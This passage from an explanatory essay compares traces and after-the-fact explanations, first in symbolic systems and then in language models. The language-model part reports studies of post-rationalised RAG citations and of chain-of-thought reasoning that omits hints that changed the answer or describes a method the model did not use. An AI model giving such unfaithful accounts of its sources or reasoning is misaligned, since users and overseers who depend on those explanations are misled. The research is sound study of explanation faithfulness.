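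Kühn and Birk ask whether such a tool deceives its users. They accept that developers need a trace to check that the planner applies its knowledge correctly. But they argue that the end user mainly needs an accurate assessment of the plan, and that a trace is always biased towards the plan it led to.

They also think that the solution with the best arguments will tend to be better than the planner's. RIETO can apply all the knowledge relevant to one detail, while the planner probably had to ignore some knowledge to find any solution at all. This is less convincing, because the best-supported values for each detail may not combine into a workable plan. RIETO and the planner also share a knowledge base, so a mistaken recommendation in it could lead to a bad plan and then be used to justify that plan.

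A machinist can reasonably use RIETO's answer to decide whether to run the plan, but the answer may mislead an engineer who relies on it to repair the planner. Suppose the planner chose size 15 because of a different rule, about the shape of the workpiece. If the engineer corrected the recommendation about chip sections, RIETO's explanation would change but the plan would stay the same.

### Derivation trees for answer sets

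In answer set programming (ASP), a widely used method in symbolic AI, the tool that explains an answer is usually separate from the solver, the program that finds it. The user writes rules that describe a problem, and the solver looks for answer sets. An answer set is a set of statements that satisfies all the rules and contains nothing the rules do not support.

*An XAI View on Explainable ASP* (Eiter, Geibinger and Saribatur, 2026) gives the example of a 25-year-old donkey. Its owner sells any donkey over ten unless it is a musician, and a donkey is a musician unless the owner sells it. These rules have two answer sets, one in which the owner sells the donkey and one in which it is a musician.

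Many ASP solvers use conflict-driven search. The solver assigns trial truth values to some statements and works out the consequences. When it reaches a contradiction, it records a new constraint that rules out the combination of values that caused it, undoes some of its trial values and continues.

A tool called xASP2 can then explain the answer set in which the owner sells the donkey. It draws a tree showing that the owner sells the donkey because it is old and not a musician, and that it is old because it is 25. "Not a musician" is labeled as an assumption. The tree leaves out the values the solver tried and the constraints it recorded. The tree would be the same whether the solver started by setting "the owner sells the donkey" to true or "the donkey is a musician" to false.

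Eiter and colleagues observe that most ASP explanation methods work after the fact and have to "reconstruct the reasoning". One exception is s(CASP), which starts from the statement the user asks about and works backwards through the rules, much as MYCIN did. Its search produces the explanation tree as a by-product. In the donkey example, the tree shows circular reasoning: the owner sells the donkey because there is no evidence that it is a musician, and there is no such evidence because s(CASP) assumes that the owner sells it.

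Getting the tree from the search has drawbacks. Eiter and colleagues list several common features of ASP that s(CASP) does not support, including rules that let the solver choose between alternatives. In *XAI-LAW*, Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026) decided against s(CASP) for their model of Italian criminal law. They argue that this kind of search scales less well to large problems and may return an answer even when the rules have no answer set.

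An alternative system used a conflict-driven solver with two separate explanation tools, xclingo and xASP. Over 30 test cases, xclingo took an average of 0.078 seconds to produce a tree in words, and xASP took 1.65 seconds to draw a graph. These figures show that explanations can be reconstructed quickly, but they don't measure whether lawyers understood them.

One xclingo explanation tree begins with "It is evident that Carlo (perpetrator) caused injuries to Beatrice (victim)". The facts and the links between them come from the answer set, but the words "it is evident" come from a sentence that the researchers attached to the rule, so they would appear however weak the evidence was.

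Dovier and colleagues also propose using the tool to explain verdicts that judges reached on their own. In one case, a court ruled that a defendant who held a woman's head still to take her earrings had committed robbery. The researchers encoded the facts, including how firmly the earrings were attached, and xASP drew the chain of rules as a graph. The graph can show that the verdict follows from the encoded law and facts, but it is no evidence that the judge reasoned that way.

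A tree that xASP2 computes afterwards is still more useful than Program B's explanation to someone who wants to change the rules. The tree uses the same rules as the solver, and if the solver has no bugs, those rules determine the answer sets however it searches. Eiter and colleagues add a rule that no donkey over 21 can be a musician, which leaves only the answer set in which the owner sells the donkey. A contrastive method, which compares an outcome with an alternative, explains that the donkey could be a musician without the new rule. Anyone can confirm this by deleting the rule. But neither the tree nor the contrastive explanation would help a developer predict which of the two original answer sets the solver will find first, or find out why a search is slow.

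### Asking an ontology reasoner what it needs

An ontology is a set of formal statements, called axioms, about the kinds of things in a field and how they relate. A program called a reasoner works out what follows from them. To explain a conclusion, ontology researchers look for a set of axioms that supports it, called a "justification".

They can find one in two ways. With a glass-box method, they modify the reasoner so that it records the axioms it uses. With a black-box method, they leave the reasoner unchanged and repeatedly ask it whether the conclusion still follows from fewer axioms. A small invented ontology shows how the results can differ:

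1. Every chemist is a researcher.
2. Every researcher is an employee.
3. Every chemist has a safety certificate.
4. Everyone with a safety certificate is an employee.

Suppose the reasoner uses axioms 1 and 2 to conclude that every chemist is an employee. A glass-box method reports those two. A simple black-box method might try removing the axioms in numerical order. It discards axiom 1, because the conclusion still follows from the rest, and then axiom 2 for the same reason. It keeps axioms 3 and 4, because the conclusion no longer follows if either is removed. After four queries it reports that every chemist is an employee because of their safety certificates. This argument is valid, but the reasoner never used it. If the method had started with axiom 4 and worked backwards, it would have reported axioms 1 and 2.

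A person who wants to correct the ontology needs both supporting sets, just as a clerk who wanted to keep Mara out of the laboratory would need to know both of her routes in. The glass-box record of a single run would show only one set. A black-box method can find the other by removing one of the axioms it has already reported and searching again. But the simple method needs one query per axiom, so finding one set in an ontology with 10,000 axioms would take 10,000 queries.

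*Planning with OWL-DL Ontologies (Extended Version)* (2024) uses a black-box algorithm because such an algorithm works with any existing reasoner. The system plans actions that change some facts while the rest of the ontology stays fixed, so it must find which combinations of changeable facts would imply a given statement or cause a contradiction. How the reasoner arrived at its answer doesn't matter for this purpose.

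### Proof logs that nobody can read

SAT solvers, which also use conflict-driven search, can record their deductions in detail. A SAT problem consists of clauses, each requiring at least one of several conditions to hold, and the solver looks for a way to satisfy them all. Anyone can check a solution it finds, but if it reports that none exists, users have to trust it or ask for a proof. In *Using Certifying Constraint Solvers for Generating Step-wise Explanations*, Bleukx, Flippo and colleagues (2025) point out that there have been numerous reports of solvers giving wrong answers. The main track of the annual SAT competition has required proofs since 2016, according to *Apply All, Prove Once* (2026).

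*Orthogonal Latin Squares of Order Ten with Two Relations* (2025) describes such a proof as a log of the deductions by which the solver established that there is no solution. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) gives a tiny example with two conditions, x and y, and four clauses:

1. x or y
2. x or not y
3. not x, or y
4. not x, or not y

The log has two steps. Each one names the earlier clauses it depends on, so a checking program doesn't have to search for them.

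| Step | New clause | Clauses used | Why it follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | If x were false, clause 1 would require y and clause 2 would forbid it |
| 6 | None (contradiction) | 5, 3, 4 | Step 5 makes x true, so clause 3 requires y and clause 4 forbids it |

If the solver wrote these steps as it worked, the log is a faithful account of how it ruled out a solution. The log doesn't explain how the solver chose its steps, such as why it considered x before y.

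Real logs are far longer. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, re-solved the empty-hexagon problem, which asks how many points on a plane, with no three in a line, guarantee that some six of them form a convex hexagon with no other point inside. The logs came to 174 terabytes, or about 58 billion pages at 3,000 bytes a page.

Storing the logs is also a problem. Szeider notes that an earlier project on a different problem produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. The project's website offered a 68-gigabyte archive of supporting files, but the link no longer worked by August 2026. The researchers who first formalised the empty-hexagon result kept none of their logs, so anyone who doubted it had to repeat the whole computation.

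Szeider's tool passes each log to Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, while the solver is still running. Lean checks each part as it arrives and produces a theorem that the clauses have no solution. The tool never saves the log to disk, so nobody can read it afterward. On a 276-megabyte log, this method needed about 15 times as much processor time as the fastest verified checker in the comparison.

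Szeider also proves that a corrupted or malicious log can make the check fail but can never lead to a false theorem, so users don't have to trust the solver. But a successful check is not evidence that the log is faithful, because a valid proof from any other source would also pass.

*Apply All, Prove Once* proposes shrinking logs by proving a repeated argument once, as a lemma, and applying it wherever needed. But even a short log can be hard for people to follow, because solvers work with a translated version of the problem. Bleukx and colleagues give the example of a user who requires that either x + 4 ≤ y or y + 6 ≤ x. The translation may add a helper variable to track one of these options, and the log will then contain deductions about a variable the user has never seen.

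The method turns a log into a series of simpler steps, like those in an explanation of a sudoku. It deletes each deduction that involves a helper variable and adds its reasons to the later steps that relied on it. It does the same with most deductions of the form "either this or that", so each remaining step states a plain fact about one of the user's own variables. It also replaces the translated constraints with the ones the user wrote.

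This method was up to 100 times faster than building the explanation from scratch, and the explanations were not much longer. Every step is valid, but a single step may combine many of the solver's deductions. In an extreme case, the explanation would be just one step, that the constraints contradict each other, which would be correct but would not help the user much.

### A checked proof from an AI model

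In October 2026, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis held that it takes exponential time to solve 3-SAT, the version of SAT with at most three conditions in each clause. Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a Lean-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

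The check establishes that the hypothesis is false. A reader still has to trust Lean and confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians meant by the hypothesis, as Szeider points out for theorems of this kind. But the check doesn't show how the model found the proof. Lean would have accepted the same text from a mathematician, or from a program that had tried millions of arguments at random. The researchers' simpler proofs support the theorem equally well, although nobody had posted them when the model found its own.

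Computer scientists whose results assumed the hypothesis can use the proof without knowing anything about the model. Developers who want to predict which problems the model will solve next, or correct its failures on others, need evidence about how it works, which the proof alone doesn't provide.

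## Sources a language model cites and sources it used

A language model can cite a good source for an answer without having used it. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds documents that seem relevant to the question and adds them to the text the model receives. The model then writes an answer, often with numbered citations to the documents.

A language model's citation, such as "[1]", looks like MYCIN's reply "You said so [question 11]". MYCIN took its number from its log, but a language model has no such log and predicts "[1]" just as it predicts the rest of its answer. It can also answer from the many facts it learned in training and then cite a document that agrees, which is called post-rationalisation.

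### Three conditions for a faithful citation

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful if the system retrieved the document and the document both supports the statement and had a causal effect on it. Most evaluations of citations check only for support.

In their example, a user asks for the capital of Germany and the model answers "Berlin". Document 1 states that Berlin is the capital, and document 2 states that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model took the answer from document 1 and cites it, the citation is faithful. If the model learned the answer in training and cites document 1 because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. If the model cites document 2 because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is both incorrect and unfaithful. A reader can catch the incorrect citation by opening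 document 2, but the faithful and unfaithful citations of document 1 look identical.

The difference between those two citations matters to whoever maintains the documents. Suppose a hospital changes the recommended dose in a guideline that its system cites. If the system was getting the old dose from its training rather than from the guideline, it may keep giving that dose.

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative citations, whose sources support the output, from contributive citations, whose sources helped to produce it. Wallat and colleagues require a citation to be both. If a model misreads a document about West Germany and answers "Bonn", a citation of that document correctly identifies where the error came from, but it fails their definition because the document doesn't support the answer. The contributive condition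 alone is more useful for finding errors.

### Sources attached after the answer

Some systems write an answer without documents and then search for evidence to attach. Others give the model documents but choose the citations in a separate search afterwards. Wallat and colleagues consider both approaches unfaithful by design, because the citations don't reflect how the model reached its answer. RIETO justified lathe plans in much the same way.

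If the model had no documents when it answered, the documents cited can't have affected the answer. If it had documents but a later search chose the citations, the search may pick a document the model used, but nothing ensures that it will. A model that writes its citations as part of the answer is more likely to cite the documents it used, though this isn't guaranteed either.

### Planting words in other passages

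Wallat and colleagues tested how often Command R+, a model Cohere trained to answer from documents, post-rationalises. They gave it real users' questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase from the model's answer, such as "Emperor penguin", onto the end of another passage and ran the model again. Adding the phrase doesn't make that passage evidence for the answer, so they treated a citation of it as a sign of post-rationalisation.

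When the researchers added the phrase to a random passage, the model cited that passage in 12 per cent of cases (116 of 936). The rate was 57 per cent for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55 per cent for passages it had cited for something else. The 57 per cent figure measures how often the model cited one kind of altered passage, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract describes up to 57 per cent of citations as lacking faithfulness.

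Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the experiment with a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited a passage about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of the answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the passage about Ledger was still available.

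They also added a control that the original experiment lacked. A model might cite a doctored passage for reasons unrelated to the planted words, so they measured how often it cited the same passage without those words and subtracted that rate. The table gives the range across four sets of questions.

| Where the researchers planted the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Difference in percentage points |
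|---|---|---|---|
| A retrieved passage that the answer had not cited | 2.9–14.8% | 0% | 2.9 to 14.8 |
| A passage from a different question | 2.2–10.8% | 0–0.9% | 2.1 to 10.8 |
| A passage that the answer had cited for another sentence | 78.9–89.6% | 100% | −21.1 to −10.4 |

The zero in the first row follows from the design. Deleting the planted words restores the original text exactly, and the model always chose its most likely next word, so it would repeat its original answer, which did not cite the passage for the claim.

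The rates in the last row are high, at 79 to 90 per cent, because the researchers chose passages that the model already cited and this version of the test counted a citation anywhere in the answer. Compared with the control, planting the words made the model less likely to cite these passages, so the rates alone are not evidence of widespread post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations for the sentence they had copied from, planting raised the rate by 10.6 to 19.7 points, though only one dataset had enough questions for a reliable estimate. Wallat and colleagues' figure of 55 per cent concerns the same kind of passage and has no control, but they looked specifically for citations of the planted phrase, which should reduce the problem.

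### Training on correct answers

Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents, which are models trained to look up information before answering. Other researchers had trained all three from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. They rewarded the models mainly for correct final answers. This table shows how often each model cited a previously uncited passage after Khan and Bhuyan planted four words in it.

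| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

The agents did no better than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was that R-Search did 3.0 points worse on RAGTruth. The study had a good chance of detecting a change of about seven points, so it could have missed a smaller improvement. The result is consistent with the reward, which doesn't penalize an agent for citing the wrong passage if its answer is right.

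The agents had learned to run their own searches, but here they received five fixed passages, so they might cite differently in normal use. All four models had much lower rates on RAGTruth, which uses web pages instead of Wikipedia and produces longer answers, so a rate from one dataset doesn't describe a model in general.

### Whether the first source went unused

Even if four words can change which source a model cites, the model may have used the source it cited first. If the laboratory door program checked for passes first, it would admit Mara on her staff status and safety course until a clerk recorded a pass for her. It would then cite the pass, but its first explanation would still have been true when the program gave it.

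The language model may likewise have taken Ledger's name from the passage about him in the first run. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text does not change how the model reaches its answer. Checking this assumption would require looking at the model's internal states.

The citation of the cartoon is easier to fault. The model had given the same answer before the researchers added the four words, so its answer did not depend on them, and the plot summary has nothing to do with the film. But Khan and Bhuyan concede that citing the doctored passage could count as following instructions, since they had told the model to answer only from the passages and this one now contained words from the answer. They did not check a sample of cases by hand to see how often this explanation applied.

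The experiment shows that matching words can determine where a model places a citation, even when a better source is available. It does not establish Khan and Bhuyan's summary of their rates, that about one citation in seven is unfaithful on Wikipedia questions, because some of the citations that moved may have been faithful in the first run and some that stayed may have been post-rationalised. For example, the model could have learned about Ledger in training and cited the passage about him because it contained his name.

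### Changing the fact in the source

A more direct test is to change a fact in the source and see whether the answer changes too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a number, usually a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. When they changed the date of the first iPhone to 1967, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model answered 1967, so it had clearly used the passages. But when they changed the Seljuk Empire's founding date from 1037 to 1866, the same model answered 1037 and cited passages that no longer contained that date.

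The share of answers that kept the original number ranged from 1.2 per cent for the smallest Qwen model to 13.3 per cent for the largest, and was 15.7 per cent for a Llama model. The four models with at least 3 billion parameters included a citation in 89 to 100 per cent of these answers, about as often as in answers that followed the passages.

The researchers' first estimates were about twice as high because they had changed the passages but not their titles. A model could still read the correct year in a title such as "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test would wrongly count its answer as coming from memory. Correcting this lowered the rate for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from 18.7 to 8.2 per cent.

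An unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model didn't use the passage in the first run. It might have taken 1037 from the passage and relied on memory only when the passage gave an implausible date. The results fit this possibility. The 7-billion-parameter model kept the original number in 4.6 per cent of cases when the false year was two to five years off, but in 16.3 per cent when it was 120 to 200 years off. The largest Qwen model sometimes repeated the false date and added that the source might be wrong.

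A model that knows a fact may still answer from the retrieved text. The 7-billion-parameter model could produce 220 of the original numbers without any passages, yet it followed the altered passages in 191 of those cases. On this evidence, most answers depend on the retrieved text, but it is hard to identify the ones that don't.

Standard software for judging whether a passage supports a statement did no better than chance at identifying them. Abbas and colleagues attribute this to the model choosing a citation that agrees with its answer. That explains ordinary use well, where the passage and the answer would both give 1037. In the test, however, the cited passages no longer contained the number in the answer, so a better checker should have detected many of these cases.

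### Asking the model what it relied on

A user could also ask a model what its answer depended on. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven leading models questions along with a user's suggested answer. They then removed the suggestion and asked again, to see whether each model would have given that answer anyway. The models scored between 0.50 and 0.66 at reporting whether they had relied on the suggestion, and guessing would score 0.50. Most models rarely reported it when the suggestion had changed their answer.

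These models answered questions about suggestions rather than citing documents, but the study also tested a remedy that applies to both. The researchers used removal tests to find what four smaller models' answers had depended on, and trained the models to report it. The models' scores on suggestions rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. One model's accuracy on passages that argued for a wrong answer rose from 0.66 to between 0.77 and 0.84.

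Zhou and colleagues, whose standard differs slightly from Wallat and colleagues', count information as influential only if the model would rarely have given the same answer without it. A model that reads "Berlin" in document 1 but would have answered "Berlin" anyway should therefore report that it relied on nothing. The user learns from this whether the document made a difference, but not whether the model read the answer there.

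Rewarding a model for good citations does not necessarily reward it for using the sources it cites. In *Does Faithfulness-Guided Alignment Hurt Accuracy?*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models for citing the right documents and for reasoning that a second model judged to be consistent and supported by those documents. On one set of questions, the "faithfulness" score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 58.5 to 83.9 per cent. A model that could already answer without the documents could earn the same score by writing a well-supported argument for its answer, so the score measures the quality of the argument and not its role in producing the answer.

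### How one model decides to cite

In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, Van Dort and Heuss (2026) examined the internal workings of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They asked it questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" twice, once with a document that gave the answer and once with an irrelevant document of similar form. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether the model became more likely to write the opening bracket of a citation or the full stop that would end the sentence.

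The model first matches names between the document and the question. An early part of the network marks "Uganda" in the document, and the model carries this information to the same word in the question. Changing the internal values at that second "Uganda" was enough to restore or prevent the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Many components in the middle of the network then contribute, and later ones raise the probability of a citation once the model reaches its answer. Disrupting one of the middle components removed more than 60 per cent of the citing behaviour, but no single component could restore most of it.

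The researchers could also control citations. Strengthening the components that promote citing by 20 per cent restored more than 90 per cent of missing citations and hardly affected the accuracy of the answers. Weakening the components that citing depends on removed 9 of 13 unwanted citations.

If the model cited a document because it took the answer from it, the internal values at the answer, "Kampala", should be central to the decision to cite. Van Dort and Heuss found that they were not among the most important. They conclude that citing can run in parallel with answering and rely on shallow cues such as matching names. This would help explain why inserting "Heath Ledger plays the" into a cartoon summary can lead the model to cite it.

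However, they did not trace how the model produces the answer itself, so they could not show that the two processes are separate. Their document pairs also make it hard to tell name-matching from a proper check of relevance, because the relevant document both names Uganda and gives its capital. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test. The main analysis covers one model with one short document at a time.

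### Matching an answer to the training text

When a model answers from what it learned in training, no retrieved document is the source, but some of the text it learned from may be available. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a tool that searches the full training data of a family of open models. For the largest of them, this comes to 3.2 billion documents. The tool works as follows:

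1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the stretches that are long or contain unusual words.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely their wording matches the question and the whole answer.

In one example, a model wrote that the Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", and OLMoTrace found training documents containing the same words. The search takes about 4.5 seconds and happens after the model has finished, so it has no effect on the answer.

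A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from the matching document, since the model may have seen the same fact in many others. A match also doesn't show that the claim is true, because the document may be unreliable or may quote the claim to reject it. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating the documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

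To apply the deletion test to a training document, researchers remove it and retrain the model. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) did this for passages of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) that a model could complete exactly when given the first half. After they removed every exact copy, the retrained model still completed about 40 per cent of the passages. The training data still contained near-copies and shorter fragments of some passages, and others followed predictable patterns such as counting. When they also removed partial overlaps, the figure fell to about 1 per cent. A model can therefore sometimes produce a passage without training on an exact copy, but similar text may still have influenced the output.

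Small changes in wording can also hide a source from OLMoTrace, which looks for exact matches. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports that OLMoTrace was much worse than a competing method at finding the source of code longer than 15 tokens once someone had renamed its variables and functions.

Another approach is to look for training examples that the model represents internally as similar to its output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a model that can list such examples, but notes that they did not necessarily cause the output.

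Influence methods try to measure a training example's causal effect by estimating, without retraining the model, how it would have changed if that example had been left out. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, compared one such method with an ordinary text search on a model with 8 billion parameters. To check the results, they trained the model for one more step on each example found and measured whether the correct answer became more likely.

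The text search was better at finding passages that stated the fact, while the influence method was better at finding examples that made the model more likely to give the answer. Many of those examples did not state the fact, and some only made a common name or type of answer more likely. For the question about Germany, a page that says Berlin is the capital might therefore be better evidence for the answer but influence the model less than a page that merely mentions Berlin. The two kinds of example overlapped more in larger models and in models with more training.

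Influence scores are estimates. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested them by training small models with and without the sentences that contained a particular fact or grammatical construction. The highest-scoring examples were relevant on average but did not always contain that fact or construction.

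## Reasoning that a language model writes out

A language model can also explain an answer without citing a source, by writing out the steps that lead to it. This written reasoning, called chain of thought, normally comes before the answer, and developers now train many models to produce it even when the user doesn't ask for it. It can look much like MYCIN's printout of the rules it applied, but the model has no log to copy from and generates the reasoning the same way it generates the answer.

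### Text that the model reads back

In each round of computation, a model takes all the text so far as input and adds one token. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues write this as S<sub>k+1</sub> = S<sub>k</sub> ⊕ M(S<sub>k</sub>) in *State over Tokens* (2025), where S<sub>k</sub> is the text after k rounds, M is the model and ⊕ means adding the new token to the end. Only the text needs to carry over from one round to the next, because the model could recompute from it any internal values it stores to save time.

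Levy and colleagues compare the model to a person who is solving a problem on a whiteboard and whose memory resets every ten seconds. Between resets, the person can read the board and add one word. They would have to write down intermediate results to keep them, but they could leave out the mental arithmetic behind each result and use abbreviations that nobody else understands.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) explains why such notes help. A model can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence during one round, so it can't reliably do a calculation whose length grows with the problem. Writing steps gives it more rounds. Theorists have proved that an idealised version of the model can simulate t steps of any computer program in t rounds. When a problem is too long for a single round, part of the calculation therefore has to go through the text.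 This is a reason to take written reasoning more seriously than Program B's explanations, which played no part in producing its answers, though the words may still not mean to the model what they mean to a reader.

A program's notes can leave out steps in its calculation, even when it relies on those notes. For example, a program that calculates the Catalan numbers (1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 and so on) writes down each result and reads the list back, because each number depends on all the earlier ones. It needs the list to calculate 42, but the list doesn't include the sum that produces 42, which is 14 + 5 + 4 + 5 + 14. If the program calculated two numbers per round and wrote down only the second, the list would shrink to 1, 5, 42.

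Levy and colleagues also describe a version that adds 10 to each number before writing it and subtracts 10 when reading it back. The list becomes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, and the program still reports the right answer, 42. Someone who read the 15 as 15 instead of 5 would misunderstand the calculation, even though the program did use that entry.

These examples prove that an answer can depend on text that doesn't explain it, but not that language models write in a private code. Models learn from human writing, in which "15" usually means the number 15. Levy and colleagues cite stronger evidence from experiments in which researchers trained models to write irrelevant reasoning and still answer correctly. They conclude that written reasoning is not a faithful explanation, but the experiments support only the weaker claim that it need not be one.

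Written reasoning serves as a language model's working notes for the steps to come. It is therefore not quite a trace, which records steps that have already happened, nor quite a reconstruction. In that respect it resembles the justifications in Doyle's truth maintenance system, which the program relied on to revise its beliefs. But Doyle's system used its justifications according to fixed rules that a programmer could inspect, and nobody has comparable rules for how a language model uses its notes.

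### An addition explained by the schoolbook method

The clearest example of a model explaining itself from stored knowledge comes from a study of arithmetic. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, adds two numbers along parallel paths. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the sum, and another works out that it ends in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together the paths produce 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools: add the ones, carry the 1, then add the tens.

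That description is a valid way to reach 95, but the study found that the model used a different method. The mismatch is less strange given how models learn. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the research, notes that models develop these strategies in training and that nobody programs them directly. A model can learn to add by any method that gives the right number, and can separately learn from people's writing how to describe addition.

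The model's explanation closely resembles Program B's because one process produced the answer and another supplied a standard argument that fits it. If someone could erase only the model's knowledge of how schools teach carrying, the model should still answer 95.

The same words could be faithful if the model wrote them before answering. Suppose it wrote "6 + 9 = 15, write 5, carry 1" and then used the carried 1 to work out the tens. Changing that 1 to a 2 would change the answer to 105. The text would accurately describe the column-by-column calculation, although the model might still get 6 + 9 by some unwritten method.

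### People who report reasons from general theories

Psychologists had found something similar in people long before. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements, and that when asked for their reasons, they rely on general theories about what would plausibly cause such a response. In one experiment, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the pair on the far right. They gave reasons such as quality, and almost all denied that position had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that such reports will be accurate when the real cause is also an obvious one.

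Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon developed the main criticism of this evidence, which is that it mostly concerns explanations people give afterwards. By then, people may have forgotten what they were thinking, or they may be asked about something they never noticed. Someone who thinks aloud while solving a problem can report what they are attending to at that moment, and Ericsson and Simon argued that such reports are useful data about how people think. Their criticism doesn't refute the stockings result, but it limits what can be concluded from it.

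In one test on images, explanations that language models wrote after answering tracked what influenced their answers more closely than steps they wrote beforehand. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) tested eight models on 5,307 examples made from 3,361 photographs. Each example pairs an original photograph with a copy edited to remove a single object, such as a backpack. The test measured how far the edit shifted the probabilities of the possible answers. An explanation should be more likely to mention the object when removing it caused a large shift, and explanations written after the answer followed this pattern more closely than steps written before it.

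The result is a reason not to trust a model's written reasoning just because it comes before the answer. It may apply less to models trained to reason at length, because the researchers switched off special reasoning modes where they could. Many questions about photographs also need no long calculation, so the written steps may have been of little use. The editing was also imperfect, with the edit and its description correct in 88 per cent of the 141 examples the researchers checked by hand.

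### Hints that change the answer

In a common test of written reasoning, researchers ask a model the same question once without a hint and once with one, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is A." If the model switches to A, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023 and found that models rarely mentioned the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues reported that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, acknowledged such hints 39 per cent of the time.

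That figure depends heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, collected 10,276 cases in which 12 models had switched to a hinted wrong answer, and scored the same texts in three ways. A search for set phrases counted 74.4 per cent as faithful. Adding a panel of three language models to judge the texts the search had missed raised this to 82.6 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4, used separately to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer, counted 69.7 per cent as faithful.

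| Texts scored | Phrase search plus panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| Hints that appeal to someone's opinion | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| Hints about how a grader will mark the answer | 80.6% | 77.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by one method and seventh by the other. The two methods' results differed most for hints that appeal to someone's opinion. In 883 of those cases, the text was faithful by the panel method but not by Sonnet's judgment; the reverse happened twice. A model might write "the professor suggests A, but let me work it out" and then give other reasons for choosing A. That text mentions the hint without presenting it as a reason. Sonnet's stricter question is closer to what faithfulness means, though Sonnet, too, could judge only the text.

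Reasoning that omits a decisive hint may still be faithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it classed at least 80 per cent of the texts as unfaithful in every setting. One of the other tests they applied to the failed texts replaced the reasoning with three dots. This changed the answer in more than 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent in one, so in those cases the reasoning had affected the answer even though it left out the hint.

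Zaman and Srivastava argue that many such texts are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a short text can't list everything that influenced a large network. To test this, they generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one in a batch would mention the hint. With batches of 16, the chance for hints from a professor came close to 90 per cent for one model and stayed below 50 per cent for the other two. Larger batches made little difference when the hint was hidden in formatting or in data attached to the question.

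The 90 per cent figure is less reassuring than it sounds because a user normally sees one response, not a batch of 16. If each response had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the hint, a batch of 16 would contain at least one mention about 89 per cent of the time, but a single response would leave out the hint 87 per cent of the time.

Whether the omission makes the text unfaithful depends on how the hint affected the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes between a prompt that affects the answer through the reasoning and one that affects it directly. Suppose the professor's opinion leads a model to write steps that favour A, and those steps lead it to answer A. The steps are faithful because they produced the answer, but they leave out why the model wrote them. In other cases, adding the hint changes the answer but hardly changes the reasoning, so the text looks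 like an explanation of an answer it didn't produce.

Zaman and Srivastava found that some of a hint's influence passed through reasoning that never mentioned it. This supports their distinction, but a reader who sees only the final text can't tell whether the hint worked this way. The omission is serious either way, because the model would have given a different answer without the hint.

### Editing the steps

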